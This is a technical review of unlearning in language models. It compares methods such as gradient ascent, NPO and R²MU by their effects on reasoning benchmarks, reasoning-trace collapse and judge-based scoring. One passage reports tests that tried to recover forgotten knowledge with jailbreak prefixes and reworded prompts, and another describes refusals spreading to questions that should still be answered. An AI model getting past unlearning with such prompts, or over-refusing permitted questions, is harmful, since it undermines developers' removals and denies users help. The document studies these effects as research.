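In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested the same unlearned models on BBH, where the models wrote out their reasoning, and on TriviaQA, where they wrote short answers. The researchers removed knowledge of one famous person, such as Stephen King, from each copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, and averaged the scores over 100 people. They used no retain set. The forget set consisted of passages about the person that the original model had written. In a separate run, they applied GA to Wikipedia text instead.

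The table gives the results for the Llama model. The second column shows how much of the correct answer the model still gave when asked about the forgotten person.

| Method | Forgotten person | BBH | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 42.3 | 53.5 | 65.7 |
| GA | 41.9 | 42.0 | 52.5 | 64.9 |
| GA on Wikipedia text | 41.4 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 65.5 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 41.5 | 41.2 | 64.8 |
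| Direct preference optimization | 41.9 | 42.0 | 25.8 | 64.1 |
| Refusal training | 33.1 | 41.4 | 59.3 | 65.4 |
| Steering activations, weights unchanged | 34.8 | 26.3 | 17.9 | 64.8 |
| Instruction in the prompt, weights unchanged | 12.8 | 39.3 | 48.2 | 63.6 |

Unlearning generally reduced recall more than reasoning. NPO lowered the model's TriviaQA score by 23% and its BBH score by 2%. Direct preference optimization, which here trained the model to prefer invented descriptions of the person, halved the TriviaQA score and left the BBH score almost unchanged. Jin and colleagues think that rewarding invented facts about one person encourages the model to make things up in general.

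This comparison is fairer than one with MMLU, because both BBH and TriviaQA require the model to write its answers. BBH requires longer answers, so a general fault in text generation should lower its score more. The scores moved the other way, which such a fault can't explain.

TriviaQA answers receive an F1 score, which falls when the model adds words that aren't in the reference answer. This may be why refusal training, which teaches the model to reply briefly, raised the TriviaQA score. Wordier answers could also explain part of NPO's drop in score.

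Guessing also raises BBH scores, because some of its tasks offer only a few options. If guessing gets a quarter of BBH right, NPO still lost only 5% of the above-chance score, but steering the activations lost over 90% of it, compared with 67% on TriviaQA. The correction also makes BBH's proportional loss larger than TriviaQA's, instead of smaller, for one method that changes the weights. When Jin and colleagues ran GA on Wikipedia text with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, BBH fell to 37.8 and TriviaQA to 43.8.

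TriviaQA, which asks about people, books and films, is also closer to the forget set than BBH is, and unlearning does more harm to nearby knowledge. *PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) measured this with GA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using sets of 50 Wikipedia passages as forget sets. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3 points for the forgotten passages, 3.6 points for other passages on the same topic and 2.9 points for distant topics. RWKU therefore shows that forgetting a person harms trivia more than logic puzzles, but it does not establish that unlearning harms recall more than reasoning.

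The result is also consistent with the large losses in the Qwen reasoning model. A slip rate of one token in 12,000 could explain that model's drop on MATH-500. At the same rate, a BBH solution of 150 tokens would go wrong about 1% of the time, which would lower a score of 42.3 by half a point.

Unlearning barely lowered Phi-3 Mini's scores on general benchmarks. Its score on the forgotten person fell from 51.8 to 21.6 with GA and 23.8 with NPO, while its BBH score went from 39.5 to 38.7 and 39.8, respectively. Its TriviaQA score was only 15.1 before unlearning and didn't fall with either method.

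Each of these models forgot one person. When Jin and colleagues used GA to make the Llama model forget many people at once, it began to collapse at 30 people.

### Arithmetic after forgetting mathematics

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest losses, with GA lowering Qwen-2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 80.1% to zero. However, this was not a side effect, because the forget set came from NuminaMath-1.5, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions, and the model was supposed to get worse at mathematics. Xu and colleagues used no retain set in this experiment because they saw no clear way to define one.

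Xu and colleagues ran each method in four settings, each pairing a learning rate with a number of removal requests. The requests arrive one after another, and each one changes the model produced by the previous one. After the last request, they briefly fine-tuned the model on the material it had just unlearned, a step they call relearning, to test whether the loss was reversible.

| Learning rate | Requests | GA: GSM8K after unlearning | GA: after relearning | NPO: GSM8K after unlearning | NPO: after relearning |
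|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 6 | 0% | 83.2% | 74.1% | 82.6% |
| 0.000005 | 6 | 0% | 77.8% | 71.8% | 75.7% |
| 0.00003 | 6 | 0% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.000005 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |

NPO's losses of 6.0 and 8.3 points in the two mildest settings are about four and five standard errors, so they are real, but they are surprisingly small for a method that was unlearning mathematics. With a higher learning rate or more requests, NPO did as much damage as GA.

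Even GA doesn't always reduce the score to zero. After a single request at a learning rate of 0.000003, the GSM8K score fell only to 73.3%. Doubling the learning rate brought it down to 30.2%.

The MATH scores are harder to believe. Qwen scored 9.0% before unlearning, and 21.5% and 24.1% after NPO in the two mildest settings. A model that solves 80% of GSM8K should solve far more than 9% of MATH, so the grader probably marked correct answers wrong when they weren't in the required format. NPO may therefore have changed only how the model presents its answers, so the rise isn't good evidence that unlearning improves reasoning.

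### Arithmetic after forgetting abstracts and code

A second experiment by Xu and colleagues is more relevant to collateral damage. They made Yi-6B, an ordinary model with 6 billion parameters, forget abstracts of scientific papers and code from GitHub. They tested it on GSM8K, whose school word problems have little in common with either, and on CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge on which guessing scores 20%.

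| Method | Learning rate | Requests | Accuracy on forget set | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | GSM8K after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | – | 78.9% | 73.1% | 39.6% | – |
| GA | 0.000003 | 100 | 16.8% | 69.5% | 12.3% | 39.9% |
| GA | 0.000005 | 100 | 9.1% | 19.6% | 0% | 39.9% |
| GA | 0.00003 | 6 | 36.3% | 69.1% | 5.8% | 18.4% |
| Gradient difference | 0.000003 | 100 | 78.8% | 77.0% | 37.5% | 39.0% |
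| Gradient difference | 0.00003 | 6 | 77.0% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 7.3% |
| NPO | 0.000005 | 100 | 50.1% | 72.9% | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| NPO | 0.00003 | 6 | 71.6% | 71.7% | 24.7% | 2.0% |
| NPO | 0.00003 | 100 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

In several of these runs, the model lost most of its arithmetic ability while its knowledge score barely changed. With GA at the highest learning rate and six requests, the model lost 85% of its GSM8K score and 8% of its above-chance CommonsenseQA score. With NPO in the same setting, the losses were 38% and 3%. The Qwen reasoning model showed the same pattern, but here it is much more extreme and occurs without a long reasoning trace.

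CommonsenseQA, though, only requires the model to choose an option, so faulty text generation could again be responsible. If a solution takes 150 tokens, an error in about one token in 80 would reduce GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 5.8%. The same error rate would lower accuracy on one-token answers by only about a percentage point. The perplexity figures also point to a fault in generation. After this GA run, perplexity on retained text had risen from 7.8 to infinity because the model gave some of the actual tokens a probability of practically zero, yet it still chose the right option 69% of the time.

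The model forgot hardly anything in the two gradient difference runs shown, so they are weak evidence that the method protects arithmetic. NPO at a learning rate of 0.000005 is a better example of unlearning with little harm to reasoning. Accuracy fell by 29 points on the forget set and by 2.1 points on GSM8K, which is about one standard error. Accuracy at predicting retained text of the same kind also fell, from 65.5% to 52.3%, so the damage extended beyond the forget set but didn't reach school arithmetic.

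### What relearning restores

On Qwen, relearning restored GSM8K in the two mildest settings. The relearning data were mathematics problems, so some of that recovery could come from new practice. The Yi results rule out this explanation for at least some models. Yi scored 0% on GSM8K after 100 GA unlearning requests at a learning rate of 0.000005, and a short fine-tuning run on abstracts and code raised its score to 39.9%. Those texts can hardly have taught the model to solve word problems from scratch, so unlearning must have suppressed the ability without erasing it.

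A score of zero on GSM8K doesn't indicate whether the model can regain the ability. GA at a learning rate of 0.00003, again with 100 requests, also reduced Yi's score to zero, but this time relearning restored nothing. The two models' activations already differed before relearning. Xu and colleagues measured how far the average activations had moved along the original model's two main directions of variation, and averaged the distance over all layers. It was about 12 in the model that recovered and 133 in the one that didn't.

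The models that stayed at zero may not have lost the ability permanently. With six requests at the highest learning rate, relearning lowered GSM8K scores in models that still had most of their arithmetic ability, from 37.8% to 7.3% after gradient difference and from 24.7% to 2.0% after NPO. Relearning evidently did damage of its own in that setting, so a failure to recover there doesn't prove that unlearning erased the ability. Qwen's failure to recover after 100 requests at the lower rate is harder to explain, because Yi recovered with the same learning rate and number of requests. The two experiments used different models and forget sets, and either difference could be the reason.

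Relearning isn't a practical repair either, because it also restores the forgotten material. As Yi's GSM8K score rose from 0% to 39.9%, its accuracy on the forget set rose from 9.1% to 80.0%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of unrelated text also raised accuracy on the forget set, from 0% to 65.7% in a similar GA run. By contrast, rewording the input, adding a jailbreak prefix or showing the model five examples left accuracy on the forget set below 0.1%. Xu and colleagues didn't report GSM8K scores for these prompts, so it is unclear whether a better prompt could recover suppressed arithmetic.

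### A model that kept its arithmetic

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* reports milder damage. Its 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 64.4% on GSM8K after unlearning 400 TOFU questions about invented authors with SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the original. Adding a term that pushes the activations for forget text away from those for retain text gave 65.4%. MMLU was 59% in both cases, and MBPP, a set of short programming problems, was 45% without the term and 44% with it.

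The results table has no scores from before unlearning, so it doesn't show how much SimNPO lowered performance. The model may have started at 65% or well above it. The scores do rule out a collapse, which is informative because the retain set contained only other TOFU questions and no mathematics. They also make it less likely that the zeros on R-TOFU were an unavoidable result of forgetting invented authors, although the models and methods differ.

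The model with the extra term gave incoherent, highly repetitive answers about the forgotten authors. The most common four-token sequence made up 47% of all four-token sequences in its answers, compared with 6% under SimNPO alone. Yet it scored slightly higher on GSM8K than the model trained with SimNPO alone. Unlearning can therefore make a model incoherent on one subject while leaving it able to write out a solution on another.

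### Conversation scores and MMLU

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, removed books one at a time from two models, as a developer might after a series of copyright claims. They tested the models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that covers writing and role-play as well as reasoning, mathematics and coding. Another language model grades the MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10. The study's version of gradient difference combines GA with a KL penalty on other books and a term that trains the model to give unrelated continuations.

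| Model and method | Books removed | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before unlearning | 0 | 66.2% | 8.18 |
| Gradient difference | 4 | 65.8% | 8.03 |
| Gradient difference | 5 | 64.0% | 4.94 |
| Gradient difference | 10 | 60.8% | 4.48 |
| GA | 5 | 31.0% | 7.57 |
| GA | 10 | 20.0% | 7.43 |
| NPO | 10 | 54.8% | 8.00 |
| Mistral-7B, before unlearning | 0 | 60.7% | 7.46 |
| Gradient difference | 4 | 60.4% | 7.24 |
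| Gradient difference | 5 | 60.6% | 2.84 |

Unlearning the fifth book, *Pride and Prejudice*, with gradient difference lowered the Llama model's score by three points on MT-Bench and by less than two percentage points on MMLU. Mistral's MT-Bench score fell further, but its MMLU score didn't fall.

The Mistral result is probably a failure of text generation. Dou and colleagues had the models continue passages from books they were not meant to forget, and measured how many words the continuations shared with the originals. Mistral's overlap dropped from 0.23 to 0.05 at the fifth book, so it could no longer write a plausible next paragraph. The Llama model's overlap stayed at about 0.24. It could still continue a story but did much worse at answering questions, possibly because of damaged reasoning, trouble following instructions or something else. Scores for each MT-Bench category would help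 to distinguish these explanations, but Dou and colleagues give only the average.

GA on the Llama model produced the opposite result. MMLU fell to 20.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but the model still scored 7.43 for conversation, which it could not have done with no knowledge left. A score so far below chance on some 14,000 questions suggests that the model often failed to answer in the required form, so MMLU can exaggerate damage as well as miss it.

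Dou and colleagues treat MMLU as a test of general reasoning and describe GA's fall to 31.0% as a rapid degradation of that ability. By this measure, GA severely damaged the Llama model's reasoning, while gradient difference largely preserved it. But on MT-Bench, which includes questions that require written reasoning, the model scored higher after GA than after gradient difference.

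## What damaged reasoning traces look like

Reading a reasoning trace usually shows whether the model made a wrong calculation or never finished reasoning, which a benchmark score doesn't show. Yan and colleagues read what unlearned models wrote about authors they were meant to forget and sorted the failures into three overlapping groups: invented facts, broken structure and collapsed language. Together with cases from other papers, their examples show five kinds of failure: repetition, a trace that never ends, no trace at all, a fluent trace with invalid steps, and refusals that spread to questions the model should still answer.

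### Five kinds of failure

Repetition is the easiest kind of damage to recognise. Maccoby and Wang used R²MU, which extends RMU to reasoning traces, to make a model forget an invented author, then asked it which award he had won. The trace had 1,523 "sentences", of which 1,000 were a lone full stop and 517 were a comma and a full stop. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that models that read images and text often repeated "wait" or "thinking" after R²MU. Its *Supplemental Material* shows a trace written after GA that counts from 1 to 9, then 0, and starts again, followed by an empty answer.

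A trace that never closes often contains a loop. In another of Maccoby and Wang's examples, their R²MU model was asked what inspired the fictional author Kalkidan Abera to write about health. It wrote disconnected phrases, opened a second think tag and then produced endless blank lines. But a missing closing tag alone doesn't prove collapse, because an undamaged model can also hit the length limit on a hard problem.

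Some models stop writing a usable trace after unlearning. Li, Chen and Ding found this with GA and NPO in their experiment on real public figures. On the newer DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gradient difference and R²MU had the same effect. The paper doesn't give the share of responses affected. After GA, the newer model lost its usable trace but kept about three quarters of its accuracy on the retained questions.

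A fluent trace with invalid steps is harder to spot. Yan and colleagues asked a model trained with GA for the genre of Nikolai Abilov, another invented author. In its trace, the model named two of his books, inferred from the titles that they concern Kazakhstan, added a Man Booker Prize and concluded that his genre is "Kazakhstani Literature". Yan and colleagues class these claims as unsupported. After refusal training, the model considered steampunk and cyberpunk before it "remembered" the same answer. Yan and colleagues also found that as the forgotten answer became less likely during GA, other facts gained probability but refusals hardly did.

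Refusals can also spread to questions the model should still answer. A model trained to forget one public figure might say it doesn't know where a different one was born. Li, Chen and Ding found that the newer model answered at most 6% of the retained questions correctly after two of the three kinds of refusal training. They attribute this to excessive refusal but don't count refusals separately from other wrong answers. All the retained questions were about people, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would also refuse a mathematics problem.

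Refusal training can also produce too few refusals. Maccoby and Wang's refusal-trained model mostly still revealed the facts it was supposed to forget. It gave a coherent refusal to 50% of the forget questions when it had to forget 1% of the authors, but to only 4% when it had to forget 5% of them and 7% when it had to forget 10%.

### Which methods break the trace

Yan and colleagues ran an automatic check for broken output before they judged its quality. A response failed if any of the following was true:

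- the closing think tag was missing
- the trace was shorter than 20 tokens, or the answer shorter than 2
- more than 40% of its four-token sequences were repeats
- more than 10% of its characters were malformed

They applied the check to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B after two kinds of unlearning, one with 40 questions about forgotten authors and one with 230 harmful requests based on STAR-1. The last two columns give benchmark scores after unlearning on the harmful requests.

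| Method | Failed check, authors | Failed check, harmful requests | MATH-500 | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | not reported | not reported | 55% | 52% |
| GA | 23% | 23% | 48% | 22% |
| Gradient difference | 50% | 40% | 52% | 23% |
| KL variant | 0% | 22% | 50% | 21% |
| Refusal training | 25% | 0% | 50% | 26% |
| R²MU | 95% | 88% | 47% | 40% |

R²MU broke nearly every trace. The GA family broke fewer, and models unlearned with it typically failed by making up facts. Maccoby and Wang found the same when they made models forget 5% or 10% of the authors. After GA, gradient difference or the KL variant, over 92% of the answers that revealed nothing contained made-up facts.

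The condition of the traces on forget prompts did not predict the benchmark scores well. After refusal training on harmful requests, no output failed the check, but the BBH score halved. After R²MU, 88% of outputs failed, but the BBH score fell much less. Damage to multi-step reasoning probably does not explain the halved BBH scores either, because scores on MATH-500, whose problems are harder and need longer solutions, fell by only three to seven points with the same four methods. The models may have refused BBH questions or answered them in the wrong form. Reading a few dozen BBH outputs would probably show whether they did.

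Yan and colleagues list identical R²MU scores on MATH-500, BBH and GPQA (47%, 40% and 30%) for the model that forgot authors and the model that forgot harmful content. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match on all three benchmarks, so one set of scores may be a copy of the other.

The same results contain a second error. Yan and colleagues combine the automatic check with a quality rating from GPT-5.4-mini into a score from 0 to 1, in which every failed output counts as zero. If 88% of the outputs fail, the score can't exceed 0.12, but the paper reports 0.35 for R²MU on the harmful requests. That is exactly the average rating without the zeros, and including them would lower it to about 0.04.

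### Collapse on forgotten topics and scores in mathematics

Maccoby and Wang instead had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label each answer to a forget question as a leak, an invention, a refusal or a collapse (an empty answer, a loop or gibberish). After unlearning with R²MU, the model collapsed on 38 of 40 prompts when it had to forget 1% of the authors, on all 200 at 5%, and on 397 of 400 at 10%. On a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the collapse rate was 91%.

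The collapse rates reported for other methods overstate how often collapse occurred across all prompts, because they are shares of only the answers that did not leak. GA's 47% rate at the smallest forget set represents 7 of 15 such answers, or 18% of all 40 prompts. Refusal training's 48% rate at the 5% forget set amounts to 16% of all prompts. R²MU's rate barely changes when all prompts are counted, since almost none of its answers leaked. The labels can undercount collapse, however, because an answer that reveals a fact and then loops counts as a leak.

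GPT-4o chose the same label as Claude for 94 of 100 responses, so the result doesn't depend much on the judge. The starting model in the Llama experiments is a bigger concern, because Maccoby and Wang used the released R-TOFU model, which couldn't do school arithmetic even before unlearning. It could still write coherently about the invented authors, so R²MU did cause the collapse on those prompts, but a less impaired model might have withstood it better. Maccoby and Wang also always took the most probable next token, which makes loops more likely than random sampling does.

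Yan and colleagues' 95% failure rate largely resolves the concern about the starting model, because it comes from the same kind of forget set and their R²MU model still scored 47% on MATH-500. But near-total collapse doesn't seem inevitable, since R²MU's combined quality score was 0.17 to 0.30 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 on the Llama model.

These collapse rates and Wang and colleagues' finding that R²MU preserves general reasoning ability can both be true because they come from different prompts. Maccoby and Wang asked about the forgotten authors, and R²MU trains the model's activations on such text towards a random vector, so garbled output is close to what the loss is designed to produce. Mathematics problems are unrelated to those authors, and R²MU's retain data includes worked mathematics, so training protects the activations that such problems produce.

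Li, Chen and Ding's results fit this explanation. After R²MU, their models scored between 49% and 57% on GSM8K, down from 62%. They also forgot much less than Yan and colleagues' Llama models, scoring 0.41 to 0.51 on R-TOFU's measure of forgetting in answers, compared with 0.93 to 0.96. Yan and colleagues trained for 30 passes over the data. A gentler run may leave more traces intact simply because it removes less knowledge.

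Forget prompts can show whether a model behaves sensibly when someone asks about the removed topic. This matters to users, who would otherwise wait for an answer that never comes, but a collapse on these prompts is not evidence that the model has lost the ability to reason. Mathematics problems can show whether that ability survives far from the topic, though they are a lenient test for R²MU because mathematics is what its retain data covers. In Yan and colleagues' results, R²MU's MATH-500 score fell by 8 points, or about two and a half standard errors. Its BBH score fell by 12 points, which is many more standard errors because BBH has thousands of questions. One would expect this larger loss outside mathematics if the retain data protected little other than mathematical reasoning.

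Neither test covers questions that are close to the forget set but that the model should still answer, such as a multi-step problem about a retained author or harmless virology. The nearest available figure is Maccoby and Wang's utility score, which involves little reasoning. It fell from 0.79 to between 0.55 and 0.59 after R²MU.

Some measures of forgetting reward collapse. R-TOFU's original measure for traces gives higher scores to traces that differ more from the reference trace, so a trace made up only of full stops can score well. Maccoby and Wang compared R²MU's output with coherent refusals from REDaCT, their own method, which redirects the trace while the model is writing. On 96% of the 400 prompts, the two parts of the measure that compare wording and meaning rated R²MU's output as better forgetting, although neither output contained the forgotten fact. Anyone who tunes a method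 on such a measure will tend to choose settings that destroy the trace.

### A model judge for reasoning about images and text

*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, introduced RMLLMU-Bench, a benchmark meant to score the reasoning trace itself in models that read both images and text. It has 20,754 questions about 653 people, of whom 500 are fictitious and 153 are real celebrities. Half of the questions come with an image.

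To build the reference traces, the researchers gave Gemini-2.5-Pro a person's profile, the image, the question and the correct answer, and had it write a chain of steps leading to that answer. They instructed it to tie every step to a profile field or a region of the image, use no outside knowledge, and avoid contradictions. Gemini-2.5-Flash then checked the trace against these rules. If it found a violation, it returned a short error report and Gemini-2.5-Pro tried again. Human experts reviewed the results and sent flawed traces back for another attempt.

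To score an unlearned model, Gemini-2.5-Flash reads the profile, the image, the question and the model's trace and answer. It replies "yes" if the reasoning is coherent, every claim has support in the profile or image, and the answer follows. It does this three times for each trace, and the majority decides:

$$\text{retention score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[v_{i1}+v_{i2}+v_{i3} \geq 2\right]$$

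Here $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge's $j$-th verdict on trace $i$ is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The bracket equals 1 when at least two verdicts are "yes".

The paper charts this score for Qwen-2.5-VL-7B-Instruct after forgetting 5% of the profiles. Every method that changes the weights lowered the score on every data split, including the more targeted methods designed for image-and-text models. R²MU did severe damage. The paper's own method, R-MUSE, steers activations instead of changing weights, but it also lowered the score noticeably without its safeguard for reasoning.

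Accuracy on multiple-choice questions provides context for these losses. The unlearning methods MMUnlearner and MANU alter selected parts of image-and-text models.

| Method | Forgotten people | Retained people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 60.7% | 54.1% | 60.8% |
| GA | 54.4% | 49.1% | 55.6% |
| Gradient difference | 53.6% | 51.1% | 56.5% |
| KL variant | 56.8% | 48.8% | 55.6% |
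| NPO | 55.6% | 52.6% | 59.5% |
| MMUnlearner | 56.8% | 53.0% | 60.6% |
| MANU | 55.2% | 51.2% | 57.3% |
| R²MU | 57.0% | 52.8% | 60.0% |

None of these methods removed much knowledge. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell by only four to seven points, yet the traces got worse. R²MU severely damaged the traces but lowered accuracy on retained people and celebrities by only about one point. This suggests that reasoning suffered more than recall, but a fault in text generation could again produce the same pattern.

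The score also depends partly on recall. An unlearning test makes sense only if the model has to recall the profile from memory, whereas the judge can read it. Suppose a model forgets that a retained person is a marine biologist, guesses that she is a chef and correctly infers that she works in a kitchen. The judge should say "no" because the profile doesn't support the claim. The missing fact would then lower the reasoning score even though the inference was sound.

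Checking whether the profile supports each claim can also lead a judge to reject good reasoning. The *Supplemental Material* includes a trace from before unlearning in which the model infers that a woman scuba dives because she is a marine biologist living in Wellington, adding that diving is popular in coastal areas. The claim about coastal areas isn't in the profile, so a strict judge would reject the trace even though its answer is correct. A trace that only copies the answer from one profile field would pass. Most of the questions seem to need little more than that, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can still reason through many steps.

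Taking the majority of three verdicts reduces only random error. If the judge made independent mistakes 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. But the same model reads the same trace and instructions each time, so a misunderstanding is likely to recur in all three verdicts. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, also approved the reference traces, so its biases affect both the data and the score. The human experts reviewed the generated data, but the paper reports no comparison between human verdicts and the judge's retention verdicts.

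Yan and colleagues checked their quality score against human annotators, who agreed with GPT-5.4-mini on whether a response passed in all 100 cases. This suggests the score is reliable for loops and empty answers, which anyone can spot. It is weaker evidence that the score catches subtle errors in logic, because the score rates how natural a trace sounds and whether it invents facts.

### Why an unfinished trace counts as wrong

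When a reasoning trace never ends, the grading program usually finds no final answer and gives the problem a zero. This is a sensible way to measure usefulness, since an unfinished solution doesn't help the person who asked, but it is a poor way to diagnose the damage.

Reporting two numbers instead of one would help:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{completion rate} \times \text{accuracy among finished answers}$$

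The Qwen-14B model's score on MATH-500 fell from 93.8% to 72.9% after RMU, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model made more mistakes or left more solutions unfinished. A model that finished 98% of its solutions and got 74% of those right would score about the same as one that finished 77% and got 95% of those right. The first result would point to damaged reasoning, while the second would mean the model reasoned about as well as before when it finished. Maccoby and Wang and Yan and colleagues checked for broken output on forget prompts, but they give no completion rates for mathematics.

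The limit on output length also affects how much damage is measured. Yan and colleagues report a MATH-500 score of 55% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B before unlearning, whereas Wang and colleagues report 86% for the same model. A tight limit could explain much of that gap, although different prompts or graders could too. With a tight limit, a method that only makes traces longer will appear to damage reasoning, and one that makes them shorter may appear harmless.

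Accuracy among finished answers is also biased, because easy problems need shorter traces and so tend to be the ones finished. A model that finishes none of the hard problems can therefore score very well. Scoring the original model on the same subset of problems corrects for this. If the unlearned model finishes 385 of 500 problems and gets 95% of them right, but the original gets 99% of those 385 right, the unlearned model has lost some reasoning ability even on the problems it finishes.

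Two further checks would show why a trace didn't finish. The first is to raise the length limit, since a slow solution will eventually end but a loop won't. The second is to insert the closing think tag and let the model write its answer. If the answer is correct, the model had probably done the necessary reasoning and only failed to stop. If it is wrong, reading the trace shows whether the model made an early error or was still partway through a sound solution.

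## Why forgetting facts could damage multi-step reasoning

It is not obvious why forgetting biographies or virology texts would make a model worse at algebra. There are four possible explanations, and several may hold for the same model. The weight updates may grow uncontrollably. Each step may become slightly less reliable, and the errors may compound over a long solution. The forgotten text may depend on the same weights as everything else. The retain set may be too unlike long solutions to protect the model's ability to write them. Only compounding errors directly predict that long solutions suffer more than short answers. The other three explanations concern why unlearning damages anything outside the forget set.

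### Updates that never slow down

GA's loss has no lower bound, but the damage depends on how hard each training step pushes. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. If a token has logit $z$ and probability $p$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

Gradient ascent (GA) pushes a token's logit down with a strength of 0.1 when its probability is 0.9, and 0.99 when its probability is 0.01. It therefore pushes about ten times harder on a token the model has already stopped producing than on one it still usually produces. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse of GA-trained models to this behavior. The push does not fade as training continues, so a late step can move the model as far as an early one.

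NPO's push does fade. Write $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)$ for the fraction in its loss. The original model $\pi_0$ doesn't change during training, so $\nabla \log r = \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\left[\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla \log r = \underbrace{\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}}_{W}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

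GA has the same gradient without the weight $W$. The table shows how $W$ shrinks as the forget text becomes less likely.

| Probability of the text relative to the original model | $W$ at β = 0.1 | $W$ at β = 0.5 | $W$ at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The ratio is calculated over the whole text, so it depends strongly on length. If each token of a 1,000-token reasoning trace becomes just 1% less likely, the probability of the whole trace falls to about 0.00004 of its original value. At β = 1, NPO's updates would then have practically stopped, while at β = 0.1 they would still be at about half strength.

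Zhang and colleagues proved how much this matters for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier with a single layer of weights. They assumed that there are no more forget examples than weights and that the forget inputs are nearly at right angles to one another. After $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ on $n$ forget examples, the distance from the starting model is, up to constant factors,

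$$\text{GA: } \frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{NPO: } \sqrt{n}\,\log\left(1 + \frac{\eta t}{n}\right)$$

Under gradient ascent (GA), the distance the model moves grows in proportion to the number of training steps, while under negative preference optimization (NPO) it eventually grows by only a fixed amount each time the number of steps increases tenfold.

The distance in this theorem is the change in the classifier's scores on the forget examples, so the theorem doesn't cover other inputs. Every update to such a classifier is a weighted sum of the forget inputs, so GA would never change the answer for an input at right angles to all of them. Runaway updates can damage an unrelated skill only if the skill overlaps with the forget text in some way.

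Language models seem to have such an overlap. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made Llama-2-7B forget 5% of the TOFU authors in about 60 steps. At each step, they took the dot product of the unlearning gradient and the gradient of the loss on other data to gauge whether the update helped or harmed performance on that data. Under GA, the harm to performance on other data was about as large as the effect on the forget set, and most of it occurred between steps 20 and 40. Under NPO, the average weight $W$ fell quickly from 1 to 0 and the harm was much smaller. Both methods affected the early layers most.

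They also tried a simple repair, which multiplies each token's GA loss by a power of the token's own probability so that the updates weaken as the token becomes less likely. With a KL retain term in every run, the model's TOFU utility fell from 0.63 to zero under plain GA and to 0.53 under NPO, but was 0.64 with the repair. The lack of this weakening in plain GA is therefore a good explanation for total collapse, at least on TOFU, whose utility questions test facts and not reasoning.

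A runaway update explains milder damage less well. RMU's loss is a squared distance and can't fall below zero, yet RMU lowered the Qwen reasoning model's MATH-500 score by 21 points. A runaway update also doesn't explain why that model lost more in mathematics than on MMLU.

### Small errors that compound

The earlier slip-rate estimate for MATH-500 counted tokens, but the same arithmetic applies to reasoning steps. If each of $n$ steps is right with probability $p$ and one wrong step ruins the answer, the whole solution is right with probability $p^n$. If unlearning lowers $p$ from 99% to 97%, accuracy falls by 2 points on a fact that takes one step to recall, from 95% to 86% on a five-step problem (typical of GSM8K), and from 61% to 22% on a 50-step solution.

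This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that every problem is affected equally. If the damage instead left per-step accuracy at 99% on half the problems and lowered it to 95% on the other half, the average would still be 97%, but the overall success rate would be 34%. The same number of errors therefore does less harm when it is concentrated in certain problems than when it is spread evenly.

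The calculation also assumes that the model never notices a mistake, which isn't true of reasoning models. If the model catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors, the success rate becomes $(1-(1-p)(1-c))^n$. For 50 steps, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | Success at 99% per step | Success at 97% per step | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 22% | 39 |
| Half | 78% | 47% | 31 |
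| Nine in ten | 95% | 86% | 9 |

Good self-correction would remove most of the effect, but unlearning could damage self-correction too. If the share of errors repaired fell from 90% to 50% while per-step reliability fell from 99% to 97%, the success rate would drop from 95% to 47%, a larger loss than in a model that never corrected itself. Part of the loss on MATH-500 from the reflection-token penalty may come from errors that the models no longer repaired.

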